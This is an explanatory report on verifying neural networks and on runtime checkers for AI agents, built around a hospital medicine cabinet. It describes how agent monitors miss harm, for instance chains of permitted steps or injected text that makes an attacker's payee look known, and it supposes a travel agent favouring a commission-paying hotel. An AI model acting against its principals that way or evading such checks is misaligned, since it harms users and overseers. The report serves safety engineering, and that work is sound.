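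| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | holds | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | holds | 6 |

These are must-do and must-not-do requirements on the network's output. Property 5 requires the network to advise a particular turn, and property 3 forbids it from giving a particular reassurance. But each property applies only within its own region of inputs. Property 3 covers only intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost exactly ahead, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second.

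The two violated properties had different explanations. Property 2 was a bad requirement, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice and the engineers decided this was acceptable. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The table made this much easier, because somebody had already worked out what the aircraft should do in each situation. The engineers who designed the system could therefore write the properties down and recognise a wrong answer. Most networks have no such reference, because people train them for tasks that nobody knows how to specify. The proofs also cover only single pieces of advice. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that an aircraft following the advice avoids collisions.

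Later verifiers made the same checks routine. VNN-COMP, an annual competition, now applies the first four properties to all 45 networks, which makes 186 instances when the other six properties are included. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled every instance within the 116-second limit. The properties held in 139 instances and failed in 47. One tool, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 instances in under three seconds. The competition also added 50 tests of whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input rises. Four tools found a counterexample in every test.

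### Why most proofs concern robustness

Suppose the hospital adds a camera to the medicine cabinet, with a network that identifies the tablet in the drawer and must never mistake a 5-milligram tablet for a 1-milligram tablet. To prove that it meets this requirement, an engineer would have to describe, as a region of pixel values, every image that shows a 5-milligram tablet, and nobody can do that. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the set of inputs a network will receive in use generally has no precise mathematical definition, so engineers usually approximate it with small regions around known examples.

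The resulting property is local robustness, which means that a network's answer for an image stays the same whenever each pixel value changes by at most a small amount. Stating it requires only an example and a measure of distance, and it applies to any classifier. Katz and colleagues tested it at five points of one ACAS Xu network. At one point, changing the inputs by up to 0.05 could alter the advice, but changing them by up to 0.025 could not. At three others, even changes of up to 0.1 made no difference.

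Robustness requires only that the answer stay the same when the image changes slightly, so it is neither a must-do nor a must-not-do requirement in the ordinary sense. A network that calls every tablet "1 milligram" is perfectly robust. If a person has checked that the answer for the original photograph is right, the proof shows that it is also right for every image in the small region around that photograph. But a photograph of the same tablet turned by ten degrees will almost certainly lie outside that region. Robustness is therefore useful evidence that tiny changes won't flip an answer, but little evidence that the camera works.

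Training a network to be easy to verify also reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way. One, trained for changes of up to 2 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, classified 84% of its test images correctly, and a verifier could certify 66%. The same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps got 57% right, with 35% certified.

Some verifiers can check more than a network's single answers. One competition benchmark pairs a neural network that controls a small drone with a second network that approximates how the drone moves. The winning tool settled all 80 claims that the controller keeps the drone stable, proving 68 and refuting 12. This is closer to what an operator wants to know, but the result depends on how well the second network imitates a real drone.

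### What verifiers could do in 2026

The 2026 competition's main track had 24 sets of problems and 3,373 instances. The year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report, it had 16 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds like those in the example above and then splits where it has to. It settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are its results on some of the sets:

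| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | the ten properties above | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | same class for variants of a sentence | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | local robustness | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | local robustness | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
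| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | local robustness | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | robustness to changes in one or more pixels | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved everything the organisers asked about VGG-16, by far the largest of these networks, but failed on more than a third of the questions about transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow only one pixel to change, so most units stay on or stay off for every allowed input, and the tool doesn't have to consider both cases. Transformers, the design behind language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLUs, and these are harder to bound tightly.

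The overall 94% does not measure the share of real problems that verifiers can solve. The people who proposed the problems chose networks and regions to suit the tools, and in several sets they removed the easy instances. The time limit was also only minutes, and a company that ran a verifier for a week might solve more.

For *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) searched four libraries for studies from 2020 to mid-2025 that applied formal methods to machine learning for safety, and kept 46 of 916 papers. The methods fell into eight groups, including bounds, constraint solving and monitors that impose rules from outside the model. The main gaps were scaling to large and complex models, connecting verification with training, and trying the methods in real settings. The lack of trials in real settings seems the most telling gap, given the many years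 of work on benchmarks.

### How a proof can fail

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers round. Take a network with one ReLU and an input x between 1 and 2:

```
h = max(0, x + 100,000,000)
y = h − 100,000,000
```

In real arithmetic y equals x, so a verifier can prove that y is at least 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the computer rounds x + 100,000,000 back to 100,000,000 and y comes out as 0. The program therefore violates the proved bound, even though the proof is correct for real arithmetic.

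Real networks seldom contain such extreme numbers, so rounding mostly matters when an output is very close to the limit. An engineer can allow for it by proving a slightly stricter property, if the maximum rounding error is known. The verifier's own arithmetic is a second source of error. Reluplex used rounded numbers for speed and restored its equations whenever the accumulated error passed one in a million. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee sound results.

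The competition's organisers had to change their rules for the same reason. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated the specification only if a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance when a fixed version of a standard program runs the network. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on how that program rounds.

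Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, and the winner gave one. Some problem sets are designed to catch these errors, for example by including counterexamples that the usual searches miss. The transformer set cannot do this, because nearly all the instances with known counterexamples were removed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances in this set, far more than any other tool, but a tool that always answered "holds" would have scored just as well. The organisers would like each tool eventually to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

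Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second. It settled 3,108 instances, and the organisers found no wrong answers.

### An industrial case

Collins Aerospace has tried formal methods on a network it might sell. The network estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, such as a bearing or a pump, from a series of sensor readings. An airline could use it to replace parts when they wear out instead of on a fixed schedule. Collins worked on the case with EASA in a project on using formal methods as part of learning assurance. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) outlines what it covered.

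The engineers checked stability, robustness and monotonicity. Monotonicity could mean that a reading which indicates more wear never lengthens the estimate. A maintenance engineer would recognise this requirement, and checking it needs no list of correct answers. Collins also gave three versions of the network to VNN-COMP, with another kind of property, which requires the estimate to fall within a certain range whenever the readings fall within certain ranges. In 2026 seven tools settled all 62 instances, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The robustness and monotonicity properties apply only near readings picked at random from test data, so proving them all would still leave most of the input space unexamined.

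Cofer also describes a check on a Boeing collision-avoidance network that had learned by trial and error. The verifier confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A counterexample like this may be more useful to the developers than the proof, because it shows what to fix.

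In a session hosted by MathWorks, Collins engineers have since presented a method for networks with a few well-defined inputs. It divides the whole input space into regions and proves that the network's error stays below a threshold in each. The proof therefore covers every input, which local robustness never does. The method suits networks that approximate a known function, as the ACAS Xu networks do, because the error is measured against that function. Cofer expected small networks of this kind to be the first that could meet aviation's strictest level, and thought that networks using camera images could not yet meet it.

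### What exists for language models

The sentence classifiers in the competition are the closest to the hospital's concerns. One is meant to recognise medical questions, so that a chatbot can avoid giving harmful advice. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to classify the sentence. The property requires every point in a box around the known variants of a sentence to get the right class. The verifiers refuted it for 61% of the boxes, even though the developers had trained the networks to satisfy it.

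The proofs for the other 39% cover only the small network, not the language model that produces the numbers. A paraphrase that nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes tests of whether small changes to the numbers that represent a text inside a model could alter its output. The models were BERT-tiny, with 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters that predicts the next word-piece. At one size of change, the method certified 40% of 50 inputs. These certificates are not strict proofs, because the method estimates its bounds and then multiplies them by a safety factor of 2. The researchers chose that factor because random samples and deliberate attacks no longer exposed any false certificates. With a factor of 1.5, the method would have certified 54%.

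Even a strict proof of this property would cover only one word-piece after one text, within a region so small that it probably contains no other sentence a user could type. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 word-pieces, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible texts that are eight word-pieces long.

Other researchers examine a model's behavior rather than its weights. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies a probabilistic logic to generated text, within set bounds. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) concerns models that make a series of decisions, each based only on the current situation. This is closer to an agent at a medicine cabinet, although a real agent's decisions also depend on earlier orders and conversations.

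To prove from the weights that the cabinet's agent never requests an overdose, an engineer would need a region containing every order and patient record the agent might read. The engineer would also need bounds that stay tight while the agent generates hundreds of word-pieces, each of which becomes part of the next input. Newcomb and Ochoa included "large language model" among their search terms, but they list such models as a subject for future research.

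## Can a verified checker enforce the requirements on an AI it does not understand?

Nobody can yet prove from a large model's weights that the cabinet's agent will never request an overdose. The hospital doesn't need that proof if every request has to pass through a small program that rejects overdoses, and if engineers verify that program. The three-line dose check is the simplest example. Aerospace engineers have long used larger versions to limit what complicated control software can do and, in one case, to protect against pilots losing consciousness. In 2026 several groups tested or proposed versions for AI agents.

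### A complex controller with a simple fallback

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A program called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the desert. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, which is a way to use a primary controller that nobody has verified to the standard the job requires. That controller can be a person, as in the F-16, or a neural network. A monitor checks the system's state and the primary controller's commands, and a backup controller takes over when necessary.

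The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. The Boeing 777 uses the same idea, according to *Certified Control* (2021). The 777's main controller is complex and highly optimised, while a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

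The monitor has to step in before the system reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule at the moment, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the controller can go on keeping the rules. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. For a car at distance d from the wall, with speed v and braking rate a:

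```
constraint set:  d > 0
safe set:        d > v² / 2a
```

At 100 miles per hour, with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the safe set ends about 125 metres from the wall. A monitor that waits for the distance d to reach zero intervenes too late to prevent a crash.

Simplex applies this to each command. The recovery region is the set of states from which the backup can keep the system within its limits. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a version in which the monitor works out what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the backup ran from then on. If the system would still be in the recovery region after that interval, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the backup takes over at once.

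The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts in R. Every command the monitor allows leaves it in R, and if the monitor rejects a command, the backup takes over from a state in R and keeps the system there. No step depends on how the complex controller works. The proof therefore gets no harder as that controller grows, and engineers need not repeat it when they replace the controller, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. This matters for AI because companies replace their models every few months.

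The proof does depend on everything else. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the backup and the monitor must run correctly in every control cycle, and that the original Simplex design covers only faults in the complex controller. The model of the physical system must also be right. If ice limits braking to 2 metres per second every second, the car needs 500 metres to stop, and a monitor set to 125 metres will let it crash. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed one of these dependencies by showing that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

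Aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance during design for complex or unassured functions. An earlier title limited it to unmanned aircraft, according to a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the standard's revision. The standard suits neural networks because engineers can apply DO-178C to the monitor and the backup.

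Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller, and that runtime assurance should add to that confidence. One reason is that the backup usually performs worse. If the agent's requests are so bad that the checker sends every order to a pharmacist, the cabinet is safe but the hospital gains nothing from the agent.

### One urgent order, step by step

Suppose the cabinet's checker enforces two limits on a drug, 10 milligrams per dose and 20 milligrams in any 24 hours. It must also make sure every urgent order gets an answer within ten minutes, and passing the order to a pharmacist counts as an answer. A patient who has already had 15 milligrams today now needs more.

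| Time | Event | Rule | Verdict | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | an urgent order for 8 mg arrives | answer within 10 minutes | open | starts a timer |
| 14:01 | the agent requests 8 mg | 8 ≤ 10 and 15 + 8 ≤ 20 | the second part fails | blocks the request and returns the reason |
| 14:02 | the agent requests 8 mg again | the same | fails again | blocks the request |
| 14:08 | the timer reaches eight minutes | answer within 10 minutes | open, with two minutes left | calls the pharmacist |
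| 14:09 | the pharmacist takes the order | answer within 10 minutes | met | stops the timer |

Blocking enforces both limits, however often the agent asks to exceed them, but it cannot ensure that the order is answered. That requires a timer that would run even if the agent had crashed at 14:00, and a fallback that can answer the order itself.

The eight-minute mark is the edge of the cabinet's recovery region. If reaching a pharmacist takes up to two minutes, the fallback must start by 14:08 to meet the deadline. This assumes that a pharmacist is on duty. At three in the morning there may not be one, and then nobody will answer the call even though the timer was verified.

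The F-16's fallback works well because its duty is simple. To avoid the ground, ordinary software only has to level the wings and pull up. But people usually use an AI agent because ordinary software can't do the work. The duties a checker can guarantee, such as that a person takes over or that a customer gets a refund, are therefore often weaker than the ones the owner cares about.

### How many rules can ordinary software enforce?

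To enforce a rule, a program needs the rule in a form it can check. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) looked for such rules in 80 benchmarks that test the security and safety of AI agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety requirements at all, and 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven stated rules that someone could check against a record of the agent's actions, and two of those stated them separately for each task. The other five had general rules, but all concerned agents with a narrow job, such as airline customer service.

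Hong and colleagues then analysed the requirements for three such agents. The medical benchmark did not include a policy, so they had AI models write one.

| Benchmark | Agent's job | Requirements | Enforceable by ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | airline bookings | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |

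Software could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Of these, 88 needed only a simple check, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The other five needed rules about the order of events or the flow of information.

The remaining 33 requirements were mostly about language and judgement, such as keeping a certain tone, not making things up, collecting information in a certain order during a conversation, or using common sense. One forbids the airline's agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and software cannot reliably tell what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that software can enforce, which blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", even if the customer writes "I want my money back".

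The 74% is a share of written requirements, so it is a poor guide to the share of harm that checks would prevent. One unenforceable rule, such as the ban on making things up, could matter more in a hospital than twenty enforceable ones. The figure also comes from only three agents, and a real hospital might write a different policy from the one the AI models wrote.

### The effect on usefulness

People often object that strict rules make an agent less useful. Hong and colleagues tested this by running the three agents with and without checks. The agents' instructions contained the full policy in both conditions.

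| Tasks | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 airline tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| 50 airline tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| 100 car tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| 300 medical tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| 50 medical tasks with a hostile user | GPT-5 | 62% | – | – |

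With the checks in place, the agents could not break these rules, because the software rejected every call that would have done so. The informative result is that they completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them. The gains were statistically significant for the car and medical tasks, but those for the airline tasks could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the agent learns from a rejection which rule it was about to break, so it can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

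Both models are now out of date, and newer ones probably break written rules less often. Hong and colleagues argue that checks are still needed where a single incident can do severe damage, because a lower rate of violations does not guarantee that none will occur.

Of the medical agent's 34 enforceable requirements, the benchmark already enforced one, and Hong and colleagues programmed 23. The other ten needed medical knowledge that the team did not have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The cabinet depends on rules like these ten, which are easy to program once a pharmacist supplies the numbers.

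### False alarms and harm built from permitted steps

A hospital might prefer a few general rules that work for any agent, so that nobody has to write a new list for each one. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five. Each forbids one kind of risky action unless somebody has approved it earlier: destroying something, switching off a protection, paying money, sending data out, or changing how a device is set. With ◆ for "at some earlier moment", the first rule is:

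```
□ (destructive → ◆ approved)
```

Kekatos and colleagues passed recorded runs from three existing benchmarks through a monitor to see where it would have raised an alarm. They did not run any agents.

| Recorded runs | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (office, travel and banking tasks, GPT-4o) | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70%) | 36 of 123 (29%) |
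| STAC (ordinary steps that lead to a harmful one) | 347 of 483 (72%) | the set has none |
| R-Judge (mixed records) | 71 of 301 (24%) | 44 of 270 (16%) |

A false alarm rate of 29% is far too high for a system that blocks actions. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and one of them is an attack. At the rates measured on AgentDojo, the monitor would raise about 293 false alarms a day and catch the attack about seven days in ten, so only about one alarm in 400 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using the general rules to choose which runs a person should review, not to block actions.

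Most of the false alarms occur because the user in AgentDojo's recordings gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again. Nobody can approve a payment, so the rule "no payment without approval" in effect bans all payments. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97% of the successful attacks but also 79% of the harmless runs, because making payments is a banking agent's normal work. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of forbidden keywords would have done equally well. In τ-bench, a benchmark whose agents must ask before changing anything, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain an approval before the change. The same rules would probably raise fewer false alarms there, but τ-bench has no attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many the rules would catch.

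Narrower rules did better because they raised fewer false alarms. Two banking runs can consist of the same three steps, reading the inbox, looking up past transactions and sending money, although one pays a regular supplier and the other pays a stranger named in a fraudulent email. A checker that looks only at the last step cannot tell them apart. Kekatos and colleagues therefore replaced the general payment rule with one that forbids paying anyone who does not appear in earlier account data. On the banking tasks, false alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while the share of attacks caught fell from 79% to 70%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but recordings from other models showed the same improvement.

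These results fit with those of Hong and colleagues. How much a rule reduces an AI's usefulness depends mainly on how closely the rule matches the harm it is meant to prevent. A rule like "never cancel a flight that has already flown" reduces usefulness very little, because no legitimate task requires breaking it. "Never send money without approval" reduces it a lot if approvals are rare and payments are part of the job.

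A rule that covers the agent's history can also catch harm that results from a series of permitted steps. The agent's 14:01 request for 8 milligrams was within the single-dose limit, and only the 24-hour total showed the danger. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, compared the two kinds of check on money transfers with a total limit of 500. The check that kept a running total made no errors, while the one that judged each transfer separately scored 50% with four of the five AI models that produced results, because small transfers can add up to more than the limit.

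But memory helps only with combinations that somebody has thought of. If two drugs are each within their limits but dangerous together, the cabinet will release both unless a rule covers the pair. In STAC, 136 of the 483 chains went unflagged because they ended in an action that none of the five rules applied to, such as changing a calendar.

A checker that relies on history also needs a trustworthy record. Outsiders write some of the text in an agent's record, and the first version of the rule about payees could treat that text as account data, so an attacker could make an unknown payee look like a known one. Kekatos and colleagues fixed the weakness they had tested by accepting only the results of the agent's own lookups as account data. The fix changed neither the detection rate nor the false alarms.

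A verified monitor can still miss violations if the log it reads is wrong. Kekatos and colleagues repeated the STAC test with VeriMon, whose monitoring algorithm has a machine-checked proof, and it flagged the same 347 chains. That is strong evidence that the verdicts follow from the rules and the log. But an unverified script had produced the log by matching keywords in the names of the agent's tools, and it classified only 47 of 54 tool names exactly as a person did. Two matching errors in an earlier version had lowered the AgentDojo detection rate from 70.1% to 61.6%. If a script at the hospital recorded "dispense" as a harmless lookup, even a verified monitor would not catch an overdose.

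### A proof with every action

The checks described so far must compute whether an action is allowed, so they can enforce only rules that a program can decide quickly. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) leave the hard part to the agent, which must supply a proof before each action that the action keeps the rules. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and performs the action only if the proof is correct. This extends proof-carrying code from whole programs to single actions, and Ciliberto and colleagues present it as a form of Guaranteed Safe AI.

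The main example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract says the agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. The agent favors a partner hotel that pays commission. That hotel is rated 5, so no valid proof exists and the booking does not happen, whether or not the Airlock detects the conflict of interest.

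Each proof has to cover everything that could happen, including what the agent does not know. For each tool there is a model of its possible effects. For a call to that tool, the agent must prove roughly this:

```
for every state s that keeps the rules and fits what the agent can see:
    the tool's model covers this call from s, and
    every state that the model allows during the call keeps the rules
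```

The model must cover the call, because otherwise a call it did not describe would have no possible effects, and the agent could "prove" that all of its effects were harmless. Contradictory assumptions allow the same kind of empty proof.

Suppose the cabinet used an Airlock, and the model of the drawer allowed for one extra 1-milligram tablet falling out. If the patient had already received 15 milligrams, the agent could prove that a request for 4 more would stay within the 24-hour limit of 20, because 15 + 4 + 1 = 20. It could not prove this for a request for 5, because the total might reach 21, so the patient would go without a dose that would nearly always have been within the limit. If another ward might also have given the patient the drug, the agent could not prove that any request was within the limit until it had checked how much that ward gave.

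Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the rules then hold at every moment of the contract, whatever the agent tries. They have also formalised the system in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Their complete theorem, about safety in the world and not only in the records, rests on seven assumptions. At the cabinet, these would mean:

| Assumption | At the cabinet |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only correct proofs | Lean's checker has no relevant bug |
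| The tool models cover every possible effect | the drawer never releases more than one extra tablet |
| Automatic control starts the system within the rules and keeps it there between the agent's actions | no limit is exceeded while the agent is idle |
| The Airlock runs as designed | the request it checked is the one it carries out |
| The records describe the world | the patient has had no more than the recorded 15 mg |
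| The rules are enough to ensure safety | 20 mg a day is safe for this patient |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | the agent has no other way to open the drawer |

None of the seven is about the agent's intelligence or intentions, so a hospital could replace the AI model without redoing the argument. But several are claims about drawers, records and patients, and the hospital would have to support those with other kinds of evidence.

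Must-do requirements get weaker protection. The travel agent receives its €300 fee only after proving that the trip is booked and the visa granted. If it has not proved this within 30 days, the Airlock ends the contract and refunds the €300. The theorem guarantees that either the payment or the termination procedure starts by the deadline, but not that the family gets its trip. A refund may be an acceptable fallback for a holiday, but it would not help a patient who needed medicine, so the cabinet's automatic control would have to call the pharmacist.

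Finding the proofs could also take longer than an urgent order allows. Ciliberto and colleagues describe how to evaluate the system, including how often agents find proofs in time and what the whole process costs. They have not yet done this evaluation, so it is unknown how useful an agent would be under these contracts.

Wu and colleagues propose a simpler design in which the agent supplies no proof. The agent must state each action in a fixed format, and a solver checks it against the current state and a list of rules. The check took 0.44 milliseconds on average, compared with about 15 seconds for an AI model acting as judge. Wu and colleagues describe their tests as illustrations of the mechanism. The test on transfers produced no errors, but this is weak evidence about safety in general because every attack in it broke one of two rules that the solver already had.

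The solver allows any action that is consistent with the rules, which is a weaker test than the Airlock's. With the drawer that might release an extra tablet, a request for 5 milligrams is consistent with the limit because the extra tablet might not fall. The solver would therefore allow the request, while the Airlock would refuse it. Wu and colleagues avoid this difference by assuming that each action has exactly one effect and that this effect is known. That assumption is reasonable for a ledger entry but less so for the tablet drawer.

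### What never reaches the checker

Some harm involves no forbidden action. If the agent displays a message telling a nurse that a second tablet from the trolley would be safe, the cabinet's drawer stays shut and its checker has nothing to reject. Harm of this kind explains most of the poor result on R-Judge, where the general rules missed 230 of the 301 unsafe records. Many of those records involve bad advice, false information or private details in a message. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that a monitor of actions needs a second check that can judge meaning.

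The contract can include such a judgement in a limited way. In the travel example, both parties agree beforehand on an AI model and a prompt for rating hotels, and they treat the resulting ratings as correct. The agent can then prove that it booked a hotel with a recorded rating of 8. How well that rating reflects the hotel's quality depends on the model, and Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a hotel could write its description to please that model.

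Other harm can occur without breaking any of the checker's rules. A contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. It might also satisfy both parties but hurt somebody else, for example by making a threat more credible. Wu and colleagues concede that their verifier shows only that no action breaks a listed rule, not that every action is safe. Neither they nor Ciliberto and colleagues estimate how much harm their rules would miss in real use.

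Hong and colleagues recommend first enforcing every requirement that ordinary software can, then adding AI models as judges for those that software cannot check. At the cabinet, the dose limits would then be backed by a proof, but the agent's advice to nurses would be checked only by a second AI model.

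## How much confidence does a proof add about the system in use?

Before installing the medicine cabinet, a hospital will want to know how often the cabinet might give a patient an overdose. The hospital cannot learn this from the proof about the dose check, because the proof's conclusion contains no failure rate. Testing produces a rate, but it cannot show that failures are as rare as the most critical systems require.

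### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose the cabinet gives an overdose on a fraction p of orders, and the orders are independent. The chance that n orders in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the hospital needs so many faultless trial orders that a cabinet with rate p would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p
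```

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. By this approximation, 3,000 faultless orders support a claim of fewer than one overdose in 1,000 orders, and 3 million support a claim of fewer than one in a million.

Aviation's strictest target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying around the clock. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the target is not excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance over 30 years of at least one such failure in a single system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

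Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examines possible shortcuts, including fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Finding the last of them would take about another 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs cause failures so rarely.

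Another shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time, which can work for slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that about 16 months of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A cabinet that handles a few orders an hour may also be slow enough, but somebody still has to determine whether each answer was right, and a fast simulation leaves out the real drawer and the real patient.

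Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of belief. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another s hours is:

```
t / (t + s)
```

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of another million. Any greater confidence has to come from something other than the test.

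### What a proof adds

A proof can supply some of that confidence because it bears on whether the system has any faults at all. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, gives a formula for this. Let q be the probability that the cabinet has no fault that could cause an overdose, and f the chance of an overdose on each order if it has one:

```
P(no overdose in n orders) = q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ
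```

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but q stays the same. If q is 0.99, the cabinet has at least a 99% chance of never giving an overdose, however many orders it handles. An observer with no prior opinion who relied on testing alone would need to see 99 billion faultless orders to be 99% confident that the next billion would also be faultless.

However, q is a judgement. Rushby notes that even if q is 0.9, a regulator who approves ten types of aircraft should expect one of them to have faults, so the second term matters too. Keeping that term well above zero requires failure-free experience equal to about a tenth of the total period, under the most pessimistic assumptions about f. A manufacturer can build up this experience in stages. Flight tests give confidence in the first six months of service with a few aircraft, and those months give confidence in the next six with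 more. A hospital could similarly run one cabinet for half a year before buying twenty.

Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons for doubting a proof. The first is that it may contain a mistake, in which case the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high, though they expected better tools to reduce this risk. The second, more basic reason is that the formal description may not match the real system and its surroundings. Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI later raised the same concern. Bridge designers allow for such mismatches by making the bridge stronger than the calculations require, but software has no general equivalent.

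A proof therefore moves the doubt from the program to the trusted base. Even a correct proof can fail to describe the real system in several ways:

| Source of the mismatch | At the cabinet |
|---|---|
| The requirement is wrong | the maximum is too high for patients with weak kidneys |
| A requirement is missing | no rule covers two drugs that are dangerous together |
| An assumption about the surroundings is false | a clerk has merged two patients' records |
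| The assumptions contradict one another | the proof would succeed for any program |
| The proof covers a simplified model | the model has exact doses, but the program rounds them |
| The compiler or processor has a fault | the machine instructions do something the source code does not |
| Data outside the proof is wrong | somebody enters a maximum of 100 mg instead of 10.0 |
| There is another route to the action | a maintenance port opens the drawer directly |
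| Somebody changes the system | an update replaces the check that engineers proved |
| A part breaks | the drawer jams open |

Engineers can extend the proof to cover some of these, for instance by using a verified compiler. The rows about data and later changes are easy to overlook. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) cites the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty configuration file for a security program disabled 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at hospitals, banks and airlines. By Shaw's account, the company first explained, in essence, that it had validated its last code release in February and had changed only data since then. A hospital that proved its dose check correct and then updated the table of maximum doses every week could make the same mistake.

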